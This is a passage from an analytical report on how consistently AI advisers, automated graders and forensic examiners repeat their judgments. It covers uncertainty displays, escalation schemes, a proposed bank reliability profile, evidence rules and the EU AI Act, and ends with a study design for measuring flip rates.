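Users can also easily misread a count of 8 matching runs out of 10 as an 80% chance that the answer is right. The count only estimates how often repeated runs would give the same answer, and 10 runs are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run share is 44% to 97%.

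Agreement among different models can mislead too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten automated graders. A standard formula converts that into an equivalent number of independent graders:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

Runs of a single model probably share more of their errors. If the correlation between those errors were 0.8, ten runs would give about as much information as 1.2 independent opinions.

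Software also has to decide which answers agree. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,976 people rate how similar in meaning pairs of answers were, with the pairs drawn from ten answers to each of 100 prompts. The best of four automated similarity scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.75 overall. On prompts from real chatbot users, the correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, depending on the score and the model. A count of agreeing answers will be more trustworthy when each answer ends in a clear verdict, such as "covered" or "not covered".

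### Agreement, stated confidence and internal probabilities

A service can estimate uncertainty by measuring agreement between runs, prompting the model for a confidence rating, or reading the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens.

Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" in one token, and gives "yes" a probability of 70%. At a temperature of 1, about seven runs in ten will answer "yes". At a temperature of 0, all runs will normally answer "yes", although its probability is still 70%. If someone asks the model for a confidence score, it generates that number as more text, and may write "95%".

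The measures diverge further when a model reasons before answering. The model may argue for "yes" in one run and "no" in another, and give each conclusion a probability of 99% by the end of the argument. Only comparing the runs would reveal the conflict.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found that JEV's internal probabilities were more informative than reruns. JEV is an automated grader that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no explanation. It changed none of its decisions in 96 repeated requests, yet 21% of its verdicts were wrong on JudgeBench, the set of hard comparisons Norman and colleagues used to test graders. Rerunning JEV would have given almost no warning of those errors, but its probabilities were often lower when it was wrong.

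AUROC scores from recent tests show how well each measure separated wrong answers from right ones:

| Measure | Model and task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between ten runs | Seven open-weight models, four medical tasks | 0.56–0.73 |
| Probabilities of possible verdicts | JEV, three grading tasks | 0.75–0.88 |
| Stated confidence | GPT-6 Astra, the same grading tasks | 0.83–0.91 |

Stated confidence has the highest scores, but it isn't necessarily the best measure in general, because no two rows use the same model. The first row, from Eryılmaz and colleagues, also involves different tasks and weaker models. A fair comparison would take all three measures from one model on the same questions.

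These figures don't justify trusting confidence scores on open-ended advice. Li and colleagues also asked graders whether general responses contained false statements, without giving them a reference text. GPT-5.4's average stated confidence was 96%, but its judgments matched human labels only 56% of the time. JEV's AUROC on the same task was 0.50, no better than chance.

### Better information without better decisions

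Even an informative confidence score may not improve people's decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, along with AI answers that were wrong half the time. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw a stated score for the whole answer, a stated score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words based on the model's internal probabilities.

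People were right 65.7% of the time without any of these displays and 61.7% to 64.8% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step made people less likely to open the answer's links (32% compared with 56%) or search the web. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the detailed scores led people to judge the answer from the display instead of checking it elsewhere.

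A test with questions from the US law school admission exam shows how a helpful warning can also do harm. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants received predictions from a model that was right 60% of the time. Adding the model's probabilities raised the share of its errors that people avoided from 27.5% to 35%, but lowered the share of its correct predictions that they accepted from 62.5% to 55%. Because most predictions were correct, overall accuracy fell slightly:

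- Without probabilities: 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 48.5%
- With probabilities: 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 35% = 47%

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result. Confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy without improving their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

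Showing users contradictions may work better than showing them scores. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers hadn't put them there deliberately, so something else about those three questions may have contributed.

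### Escalating doubtful cases

A service can also act on uncertainty without asking the user to interpret it. Li and colleagues tested a two-stage system in which JEV compares two answers in both orders and averages its probabilities. If the probability of the more likely verdict passes a threshold, the system accepts that verdict. Otherwise, it sends the comparison to GPT-6 Astra, which is much more expensive.

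With the threshold fixed in advance, the system escalated 31% of 1,610 comparisons. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On 570 comparisons from two harder sets, it escalated 74% and matched GPT-6's accuracy, but saved only about a quarter of the cost.

Escalation did not remove all errors. In a broader analysis of 4,850 judgments, JEV was wrong on about 5% of those it made with at least 90% confidence. GPT-6 was wrong on 25% of the rest, although some of the reference labels were wrong too. The method also depends on local testing. With about 100 labeled examples, a cautious rule for setting the threshold cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%, but questions that divide judges have no comparable labels.

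If a service sends doubtful cases to a doctor who has already seen the AI's advice, the doctor's review is not an independent check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. A service could have the doctor record a conclusion before seeing the advice, much as a second fingerprint examiner can work without knowing the first examiner's decision.

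A service that refers cases to a human when runs disagree must also choose how many times to run each question. With more runs, it will catch more borderline questions, but it will also refer more people because of a rare stray answer.

Asking a question many times would not reveal all doubtful advice. In the appeals-court study, on the questions where Claude 3.5 gave the same verdict every time, at most 59% of its answers could have matched the court's decision.

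### Whether to display stability

The strongest argument for showing users how stable an answer is rests on their right to know when a system could easily have answered differently, even if knowing this doesn't help them choose the right answer more often. Someone who learns that 12 of 20 runs favored one side has a reason to consult a lawyer before suing, though the figure cannot show who would win. Participants in the studies by Lee and colleagues and by Tsuchiya and Baba had to answer on the spot, so those experiments cannot show whether people seek help after seeing that the runs were split.

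The best-supported objection is that people treat agreement as a sign of correctness, which both experiments found. A label such as "10 of 10 runs agreed" would encourage this even when every run repeats the same error. A service could instead show a notice only when runs disagree. Users might still learn to read the absence of a notice as approval, but none of these experiments tested whether they would.

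Cost is a weaker objection for high-stakes questions. Ten full runs cost roughly ten times as much as one, but a service can do them at the same time, and the expense may be small compared with the harm from a mistaken lawsuit or a missed emergency. Using the model's internal probabilities might reduce the cost. Wu and colleagues found that a combination of these probabilities predicted people's consistency ratings as well as the best method based on comparing answers. They used small open-weight models, which give researchers access to the probabilities.

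There is less evidence that users will pick the answer they like. A few participants in the Nobel study favored the passage that fit their earlier belief, but they had nothing to gain from either answer. Someone who sees one run that allows a tax deduction and another that forbids it has a much stronger motive to pick the favorable one. People can already seek an answer they like by asking again, and interviewees in *From keywords to semantics* (2025) described putting several versions of a question to several models. Showing every run would at least make the unwelcome answers harder to overlook.

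On this evidence, a notice that explains the disagreement is more promising than a score. For the Colorado case, it could say that 12 of 20 runs favored one side and that the answers differed on whether the rule restricted more speech than necessary. The client would then know which point to raise with a lawyer. The notice should also say that agreement between runs would not have shown that the answer was right, though none of these studies tested whether users would heed that warning.

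## Published reliability records and legal duties

A service can tell users how much its answers vary only if someone has measured the variation. In September 2026, Mike Hsu and five co-authors proposed a standard record for these measurements in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft for comment. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, and works with MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. Banks could choose whether to adopt the scheme unless a regulator mandated it, and current law requires much less.

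### The Agent Reliability Profile

A Profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular model with particular instructions, tools and permissions at a particular institution. The institution makes a "bounded claim" that the agent works reliably within stated limits. The claim lapses if the agent goes outside any of them. Hsu and colleagues write the limits as:

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

- T is the agent's autonomy, on a scale from 0 (it only reads or suggests) to 4 (it acts without anyone's approval at the time).
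- O is the setting, including the task, the data, the customers and the country.
- A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take.
- C is the set of controls around it, such as spending caps and approval steps.

A test must be able to disprove each part of the claim. At level 2, for example, a person approves every important action. If the logs show that staff accept every proposal without reading it, the agent is at level 3 regardless of the software settings. Testers can check this by slipping in wrong proposals and counting how many the staff catch.

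The institution also sets floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. In the draft's example of an agent that reviews financial-crime alerts, one floor is that the agent never invents a fact in a report.

The strength of the evidence determines the level of assurance:

| Level | Who runs the tests | What the institution can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | Nobody; software compiles the Profile from documents and settings | This is what it believes it has deployed |
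| 2, Validated | The institution | The agent had no critical control failure in its own tests |
| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor | The same, with an outsider's tests |

An institution can reach different levels for autonomy, setting, actions and controls, and its headline level is the lowest of the four. These levels cannot be used to compare banks. That requires a separate benchmark, in which an independent assessor tests agents in a shared environment with hidden scenarios that change over time.

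A Profile also expires. In both of the draft's worked examples, it lasts one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls, whichever comes first. Some changes void the Profile, while others require only a partial retest.

Hsu and colleagues call for repeated runs, with more runs where results differ or mistakes would do more harm. They adopt many of the Princeton measures but set no minimum number of runs and no required level of consistency. They list how often to repeat a test among their open research questions.

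They also want testers to fix and record the random settings of each evaluation. This makes a test easier for others to reproduce, but testers should still change the seed between runs and record each one, since using one fixed seed would hide any instability.

### An invented loan adviser

Suppose a bank builds an agent that reads a customer's accounts, compares the bank's loans and recommends one. Its Profile might make this claim:

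| Part of the Profile | Content |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Level 2: a loan officer approves each recommendation |
| Setting | Personal loans for existing customers in one country |
| Permitted actions | Read accounts, calculate, recommend |
| Prohibited actions | Contact customers, change records, move money |
| Controls | Read-only access, officer's approval, complete log |
| Floor 1 | Never recommend a loan above the bank's affordability limit |
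| Floor 2 | Recommend the same loan in at least 95% of pairs of runs on the same file |
| Validity | One month, or until the model, instructions or range of loans changes |

The draft would not require the bank to include the second floor. Without it, the agent could recommend a fixed-rate loan in one run and a variable-rate loan in the next and still have a valid Profile, because both recommendations are permitted actions. This is a serious gap for advice. Hsu and colleagues define reliability mainly as staying within intended bounds, which suits an agent that might move money without permission better than one that might contradict itself.

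The first floor is harder to pass when the agent is tested over more runs. Suppose the bank tests 20 customer files three times each, and every run has a 1% chance of producing an unaffordable recommendation. The agent will pass all 60 runs with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%. With 300 runs, its chance of passing falls to 5%. If a Profile reported only "passed", readers could not tell which test the agent had taken.

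The headline would be Level 1 if an independent assessor verified the agent's actions and controls and the bank tested the officers' approvals itself, but the bank never tested the agent on realistic customer files. If the supplier replaced the model after ten days, the bank would have to suspend the Profile and retest the agent, even if the new model were better.

### Error rates in court

Forensic examiners have faced demands for measured error rates since 1993, when the US Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The Court listed five factors a judge may consider before admitting scientific testimony, including the method's known or potential error rate.

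According to the National Institute of Justice, lawyers used the FBI's fingerprint study almost as soon as it appeared. Donny Love, accused of organizing the bombing of a federal courthouse in San Diego, asked the court to exclude the fingerprint evidence. The judge refused, citing the study's low rate of false positives. In *United States v. Shipp* (2019), by contrast, a judge relied on an earlier firearms study suggesting that examiners might declare a false match as often as once in 46 examinations. The judge allowed the examiner to say only that the marks were consistent with the suspect's gun.

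Repeatability has played a smaller part. In *United States v. Fell* (2016), the court cited the fingerprint error rates and later studies, including work on repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability figures do not appear to have determined the outcome of any ruling that the National Institute of Justice describes.

In one respect, a Profile would give a court more relevant evidence than the fingerprint studies did, because it covers a single deployment. An appeals court made a similar distinction in *United States v. Mitchell* (2004), when it recommended that prosecutors show the individual expert's error rate rather than the whole discipline's. But a Profile might be out of date within a month, whereas the court in *Fell* could rely in 2016 on a test published five years earlier. The fingerprint results are also public, while Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled which details of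 a Profile a bank may keep private.

### Proposed Rule 707

The error-rate factor applies to expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a witness who typed in a question and printed the answer but knows nothing about how the system works. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 that would hold such output to the same standard as an expert's testimony.

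After public comment, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the rule but decided in May not to advance it. Under the revised text, a party would have to show that the output came from reliable methods that were applied reliably. That would ordinarily require an expert, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

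In its draft note, the committee expects judges to consider "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". This wording allows a weak test, because a party could reproduce even an unusual answer by fixing the random seed. The committee also suggests that an opponent might discredit AI evidence by showing "prior inconsistencies". If one side offered an AI estimate of an injured person's lost earnings, the other could run the same records through the AI 20 times and show the jury how much the estimates varied.

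Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases, but a few other commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* from LCJ, a group of defense lawyers and companies. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving toward shelving the project.

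Even if adopted, Rule 707 would cover evidence at trial, not advice to clients. It probably wouldn't apply to a judge who asks a chatbot what a word means, as Judge Newsom did, because the judge is not a party offering evidence.

### Consistent performance under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The instructions for use must also declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*. Article 13, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires those instructions to state the levels of accuracy and robustness against which the provider tested the system.

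An AI system can be consistently accurate without giving repeatable answers. Suppose the invented loan adviser judges whether a customer can afford a loan, and it is right in 90% of runs on every file. Two runs on the same file will disagree 18% of the time, but the provider could still argue that the system performs consistently because its accuracy stays at 90% from month to month.

A regulator could argue that robustness includes repeatability. The European Commission says in its non-binding summary that systems should be resilient to "errors, inconsistencies and faults". But "inconsistencies" may refer to the data a system receives rather than to changes in its answers when the data stay the same, so the phrase doesn't establish that repeatability is required. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also found legal shortcomings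 in Article 15's robustness provisions.

Measurement standards may eventually fill the gap. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks in cooperation with authorities in metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability and reproducibility are basic concepts in metrology, so these authorities would be well placed to add a flip rate to the accuracy metrics.

The information goes to deployers, such as the bank that uses a loan adviser, not to the bank's customers. Only some AI advisers count as high-risk. Credit assessment is a high-risk use, so a system that judges whether a customer can repay a loan may well be covered, while a general chatbot that someone asks about loans probably is not.

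The National Law Review explains that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 gave providers more time by moving the start date of the duties for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The duties in Article 13 start on the same dates.

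### US banks and medical software

US bank regulators issued new guidance in April 2026 on model risk management, the process by which banks test and control the models they rely on. Hsu and colleagues report that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, and refers banks to their broader risk-management practices instead. A bank that uses a language model to advise borrowers must therefore still manage the risk, but this guidance does not call for checking whether the model gives the same borrower the same advice twice. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that banks have gained flexibility, but argue that neither banks nor examiners now know what to expect. They offer the Profile to fill that gap, so they have an interest in emphasizing the gap.

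Medical software can also avoid a repeatability test. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration issued new guidance on such software in January 2026. The exemption does not require the software to give the same recommendation each time, and reviewing the basis of one answer may not reveal inconsistency, just as careful reading did not in the appeals-court study. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

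### Should publication be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory publication is that buyers and users of AI advice cannot easily measure its repeatability themselves. A bank can run its own tests, but it learns little about rival products if every supplier uses different questions and definitions. AI developers publish reports on their models, but Hsu and colleagues point out that the developer or a benchmark's designers chose the test conditions. A bank's instructions, tools and settings can change the answers, so a developer's figure cannot replace a test of the deployed system.

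A serious objection is that suppliers could game the flip rate. A supplier could bring it to zero by fixing the seed, or lower it by refusing difficult questions. It could also repeat a test until the system passed. In the loan example, an agent with a 55% chance of passing the 60-run test would have a 91% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A 300-run test would cut that chance to 14%. Hidden questions, independent assessors and a duty to report every attempt would help. Suppliers should also have to publish accuracy and refusal rates next to the flip rate, so that they gain nothing from a system that consistently gives wrong answers or refuses to answer.

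Cost is a stronger objection to testing every AI agent than to testing those that give high-stakes advice. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building AI agents, and no assessor could examine each one in depth. Hsu and colleagues would therefore give most agents an inexpensive Level 1 Profile and reserve independent tests for the riskiest. They would also let agents built on a shared platform rely on one assessment of the platform's controls. But that assessment shows only what the agents cannot do, not how well they work, so each system that gives medical, legal or financial advice would still need its own test. Rerunning the questions is cheap. Paying experts to write the cases and judge the answers costs more, but a supplier can reuse much of that work after an update.

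Frequent updates would make any published figure outdated. With an expiry date, readers could at least see when a figure no longer applies. Suppliers could also rerun a small set of cases after each update and repeat the full test if the results moved. In Sunkavalli's essay study, 20 essays were usually enough to detect a large shift between two versions of a grader. But a sample that small would miss a slight rise in the flip rate, and a supplier that reused the same cases too often might end up tuning its system to them.

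The hardest objection to answer is false assurance, because even specialists misread published error rates. The National Institute of Justice explains the fingerprint study's 0.1% false positive rate as one error in every 1,000 decisions that two prints came from the same source. The rate is actually the share of different-finger comparisons in which examiners wrongly declared a match. The agency also presents the 7.5% false negative rate as the share of exclusions that were wrong, but that share was 13.4% in the test. If the US Justice Department's research agency can confuse these figures, bank customers can hardly be expected to interpret a flip rate correctly.

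This is a good reason not to reduce a test to a single score or a seal of approval. Regulators could instead require suppliers to publish what readers are likely to want to know, such as how often an AI adviser that judges a loan affordable gives the same answer when asked again, and how often that answer is right. The first readers should be the banks, hospitals and law firms that choose these systems, since they have the staff to question the figures and the power to reject a product. If publication is aimed first at these buyers, the case for making it compulsory is strong for high-stakes advice, because otherwise a buyer may have only the supplier's word that the advice is consistent.

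## What the cases share and a study design for AI advice

Researchers have retested forensic examiners, chatbots, automated graders and agents, but with different intervals, numbers of runs and measures.

| Study | Judge | Time between runs | Runs per case | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues | 72 fingerprint examiners | About seven months | 2 | Decisions repeated | 90.3% (same finger), 85.9% (different fingers) |
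| Dorfman and Valliant | 105 firearms examiners | At least one other packet | 2 | Decisions repeated | 79.0% (matching bullets), 64.7% (nonmatching) |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | 3 models, legal questions | None needed | 20 | Questions on which the verdict ever changed | 10.6% to 50.4% |
| Shyr and colleagues | 3 models, diagnoses | None needed | 100 per prompt | Similarity of meaning, steadiness of word choice | Mostly unrelated to accuracy |
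| Xiao and colleagues | 3 chatbots, lung questions | About ten days | 2 | Answers leading to the same action | 84.7% to 94.0% |
| Ayyagari | 4 automated graders | None needed | 10 | Flip rate | 0.13% to 9.7% across all test sets |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Agents using 15 models | None needed | 5 | Outcome-consistency score | 0.58 to 0.84 on GAIA |

Many of these results overlap when converted to flip rates. Fingerprint examiners changed 10% to 14% of their decisions and firearms examiners 21% to 35%. The chatbots changed the recommended action on 6% to 15% of the lung questions, and the agents' corrected flip rates on GAIA ran from 10% to 26%. For the legal questions, the published figures give only an upper limit on the average flip rate, which would be 6% for Claude 3.5 and 27% for Gemini 1.5 if every unstable question had split 10–10. These results don't show whether people or models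 are more consistent, because each group judged different cases.

### Borderline cases and answer categories

In most of these studies, a minority of cases produced nearly all the changes. When fingerprint examiners rated latent prints again, they repeated 93% of their "usable for an identification" ratings and 85% of their "no value" ratings, but only 55% of their ratings in the middle category, "usable only to rule someone out".

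AI models show a similar pattern, with most of the variation coming from a minority of cases. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyzed a safety test in which 94% of responses were plainly safe. Most of the variation came from the other 6%, where automated graders disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

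Models may share fewer borderline cases than people do. Fingerprint examiners mostly wavered on the same prints that divided their colleagues. The three models in the appeals-court study mostly wavered on different questions from one another, though all of those questions were hard. An evaluator therefore should not assume that one model's borderline cases will be borderline for another.

The way researchers group answers changes the results for both people and models. When two firearms examiners judged the same nonmatching bullets, they agreed 31% of the time if researchers counted all six conclusions separately and 55% if they merged the three kinds of inconclusive. Merging increased examiners' agreement with themselves by less.

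### Where the comparison with forensic science breaks down

The FBI's researchers had to wait for examiners to forget their earlier answers, but someone testing a language model can repeat a question thousands of times in a day, provided the server does not return a stored answer. This makes it possible to study rare errors. Researchers could retest only four of the false identifications in the fingerprint study, but they could repeat the question that produced a model's worst answer 1,000 times.

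The larger difference is who a repeated error affects. If a fingerprint examiner always misreads a certain kind of print, the mistake affects only that examiner's cases, and a colleague may catch it. A model's mistake reaches everyone who asks the same question. Suppose 10,000 people ask each of 100 questions. Model A is wrong in 5% of runs on every question, while Model B is always wrong on five questions and always right on the rest. Each model gives 50,000 wrong answers. If everyone asks twice, Model A gives two wrong answers to about 2,500 people, and Model B gives two wrong answers to 50,000.

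A different model's answer is not fully independent either. The models in the appeals-court study agreed with one another much more often than with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that similar training may have led the models to answer alike, or that the case summaries favored one side. Systems built on a common platform can also share faults. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* warns that an error in a platform's shared list of tools could affect every agent at once without appearing in any agent's own Profile.

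A model can also change faster than a person. Fingerprint examiners were only slightly less consistent after seven months than after a week, so a test of their repeatability stays informative for some time. But a provider can replace a model overnight. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as graders, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. On the other hand, one update can correct an error for every user, while a laboratory has to retrain its examiners one at a time.

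Khan and Carriquiry point out that flaws in a forensic study of accuracy carry over to its figures for repeatability and reproducibility, because researchers measure all three with the same people and cases. The same lesson applies to studies of AI advice. If the set of questions is unrepresentative, running it 1,000 times will not correct the problem.

### Separating chance from wording

Two clients with the same problem usually describe it differently. If they get different advice, the difference may come from the wording or from chance. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two.

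Suppose two AI advisers each recommend suing in half of all runs. Adviser A is equally likely to recommend suing or settling, however the client words the question. Adviser B always gives the same answer to the same wording, but it recommends suing in response to half of the possible wordings and settling in response to the other half.

| Adviser | Flip rate with the same wording | Flip rate with a random wording for each run | Difference |
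|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| B | 0% | 50% | 50 points |

The difference between the two flip rates measures how much the advice depends on wording. Repeating only one prompt would make Adviser B look perfectly reliable, and trying many wordings only once each would make the two advisers look the same.

A tester needs at least two runs of each wording. A common shortcut is to calculate how often each wording led to each recommendation and measure how much those shares vary, but this gives the wrong answer even with repeated runs. With two runs per wording, Adviser A would recommend suing in both runs for some wordings and in neither for others, just by chance. The estimated effect of wording would average 25 points when the true figure is zero. Feng and colleagues avoid this error by comparing each run only with other runs.

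They applied the method to more than a million verdicts from six automated graders. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B compared 40 pairs of answers under 48 wordings, in both orders, four times each. At a temperature of 1, identical requests produced different verdicts about 35% of the time. At a temperature of 0, that fell to 0.6%, but the part of the disagreement caused by wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 points. The shortcut gave 5.5 points at both temperatures, so it did not show this increase.

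Suppose, for example, that a model favors the tenant in 60% of runs under one wording and the landlord in 60% under another. The flip rate between two runs is 48% when both use the same wording and 50% when each uses a wording picked at random, a difference of 2 points. At a temperature of zero, each wording always produces its more common answer, so the flip rate falls to zero with the same wording but stays at 50% with random wordings, and the difference grows to 50 points.

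The Qwen result was much milder. Lowering the temperature made the grader more consistent overall, with verdicts under different wordings agreeing 71% of the time, up from 57%. But the remaining disagreement was harder to find by repeating a prompt. Feng and colleagues found the same rise in dependence on wording with new wordings and 320 new comparisons, and a smaller rise in a Gemma model. They tested graders, so the size of the effect on advice is unknown.

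### Designing the study

A good study of AI advice would combine the forensic retest with this separation of causes. Suppose researchers want to test a service that tells patients how urgently they need care. They could divide the work like this:

| Part | Cases | Conditions | Runs in each condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 1,000 representative | 1 | 2 | 2,000 calls |
| Causes of variation | 100 representative, 100 borderline | 4 wordings × 2 providers × 3 dates | 2 | 9,600 calls |
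| Individual cases | 50 | 1 | 100 | 5,000 calls |
| Clinicians | The 200 cases used to study causes | 60 clinicians, 40 cases each | 2 | 4,800 judgments |

The study should include both representative and borderline cases. The representative cases should be a random sample of real questions, with identifying details removed. Only these cases can show how often ordinary users get inconsistent advice. The researchers should choose the borderline cases by how much experts disagree about them, because choosing cases that one model answers inconsistently would make that model look worse than the others. They should report results for the two groups separately, as the FBI's researchers did for random pairs and pairs that had earlier led to errors.

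A panel should set the reference answers before any system responds. If the panel splits on a borderline case, the researchers should keep the split instead of forcing a single answer. The answer options should also include one for borderline cases. Draft instructions for the *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, for example, let examiners rate a print as "limited value/borderline".

**Wordings.** A rewording has to leave the problem unchanged. Messing recommends keeping the task, the facts, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. Changes to the answer format should be tested separately, since requiring a single-letter answer was enough to reverse Gemini 3.1 Pro's advice about an asthma attack.

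**Providers and dates.** The researchers should send calls to the providers in random order, so that a busy hour does not affect only one of them. They should repeat the same cases on each date and save every answer, because they may be unable to rerun a version the provider has withdrawn. They can estimate the effect of dates by subtraction, as with wording. If answers from the same day disagree in 10% of pairs and answers from randomly chosen dates disagree in 12%, differences between dates account for 2 percentage points.

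**Consequences.** Some changes of advice matter more than others, so the triage study could weight them by severity. Rabanser and colleagues did this when scoring agents' rule violations, using weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. In the triage study, a change from "see a doctor this week" to "see a doctor today" could have a weight of 0.25, and a change from "stay home" to "go to the emergency room" a weight of 1. The researchers should also report severe changes separately, because a weighted average can hide them. In 100 pairs of runs, 16 minor changes produce the same weighted flip rate, 4%, as eight minor changes and two severe ones.

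A study also needs to set a penalty for refusals and referrals to a doctor. In votes over four runs, lowering Qwen's temperature to zero reduced wrong verdicts by 12.8 points and raised abstentions by 14.7 points. If an abstention counts as a fraction c of a wrong verdict, the average loss changes by −12.8 + 14.7c points, so the lower temperature is an improvement only if c is below 0.87. The treatment of ties also mattered. Feng and colleagues estimated that the lower temperature reduced accuracy by 1.9 points when 2–2 ties counted as abstentions, but raised it by 8.0 points when a coin toss settled them. Either change alone could have been due to chance, but the gap between them was statistically significant.

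**Clinicians.** The clinicians should see the same descriptions and choose from the same answers as the AI service. Several months later, they should judge the same cases again without being told that the cases are repeats. Twelve clinicians would judge each case, so the researchers can compare how often clinicians disagree with themselves and with one another. On different-finger pairs, fingerprint examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with other examiners. At five minutes a case, the clinicians' judgments would take 400 hours and would probably be the most expensive part of the study, but the study can't show whether the service is less consistent than a doctor without them.

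The researchers should publish the results for each case, including how often each answer appeared under each wording and how many clinicians chose each answer. A hospital could then see whether a 5% flip rate comes from cases about rashes or cases about chest pain.

### What 1,000 calls can buy

Suppose each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the variance of the scores is 0.20 between cases and 0.05 between runs. A system would produce these figures if it were always right on 40% of cases, always wrong on another 40%, and equally likely to be right or wrong on each run of the remaining 20%. Its accuracy would be 50%, and its flip rate, the chance that one of two runs on the same case is right and the other wrong, would be 10%, twice the run variance.

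The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value:

standard error of accuracy = √[(case variance + run variance / runs per case) / number of cases]

The standard error is √(0.25 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, with 1,000 cases run once, and √(0.21 / 200), or 3.2 points, with 200 cases run five times. Both plans use 1,000 calls, but the second is about half as precise.

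| Cases × runs | Standard error of accuracy (points) | Standard error of flip rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.6 | Cannot be estimated |
| 500 × 2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 200 × 5 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 × 10 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Two runs per case are therefore enough to estimate an average flip rate, and adding runs by cutting cases makes the estimate slightly worse. Extra runs also do little to improve an estimate of accuracy. Even unlimited runs on the same 1,000 cases would reduce its standard error only from 1.6 to 1.4 points. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition of their programming test would narrow the typical model's margin of error by only 14%.

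The calculation changes if new cases are expensive, as they are when experts have to write them and agree on the answers. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the most efficient number of runs:

best number of runs = √[(run variance × cost of a case) / (case variance × cost of a run)]

If a case costs 100 dollars and a run costs 1 dollar, the best number of runs per case is √(5 / 0.20) = 5. However, the gain in precision is small. A budget of 50,000 dollars buys 495 cases run once, with a standard error of 2.2 points, or 476 cases run five times, with a standard error of 2.1. Measuring repeatability is a better reason to pay for the extra runs, since it can't be done with a single run.

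Claims about a single case need far more runs. Estimating how often a system gives a particular answer to within 10 points either way takes about 96 runs if the answers are evenly split. With only two runs, the researchers would miss the instability in half of such cases because both runs would give the same answer. They could run every case twice and then study 50 more closely, including some that seemed stable. They should leave out the first two runs when estimating how unstable those 50 cases are, since they chose some of them because those runs disagreed.

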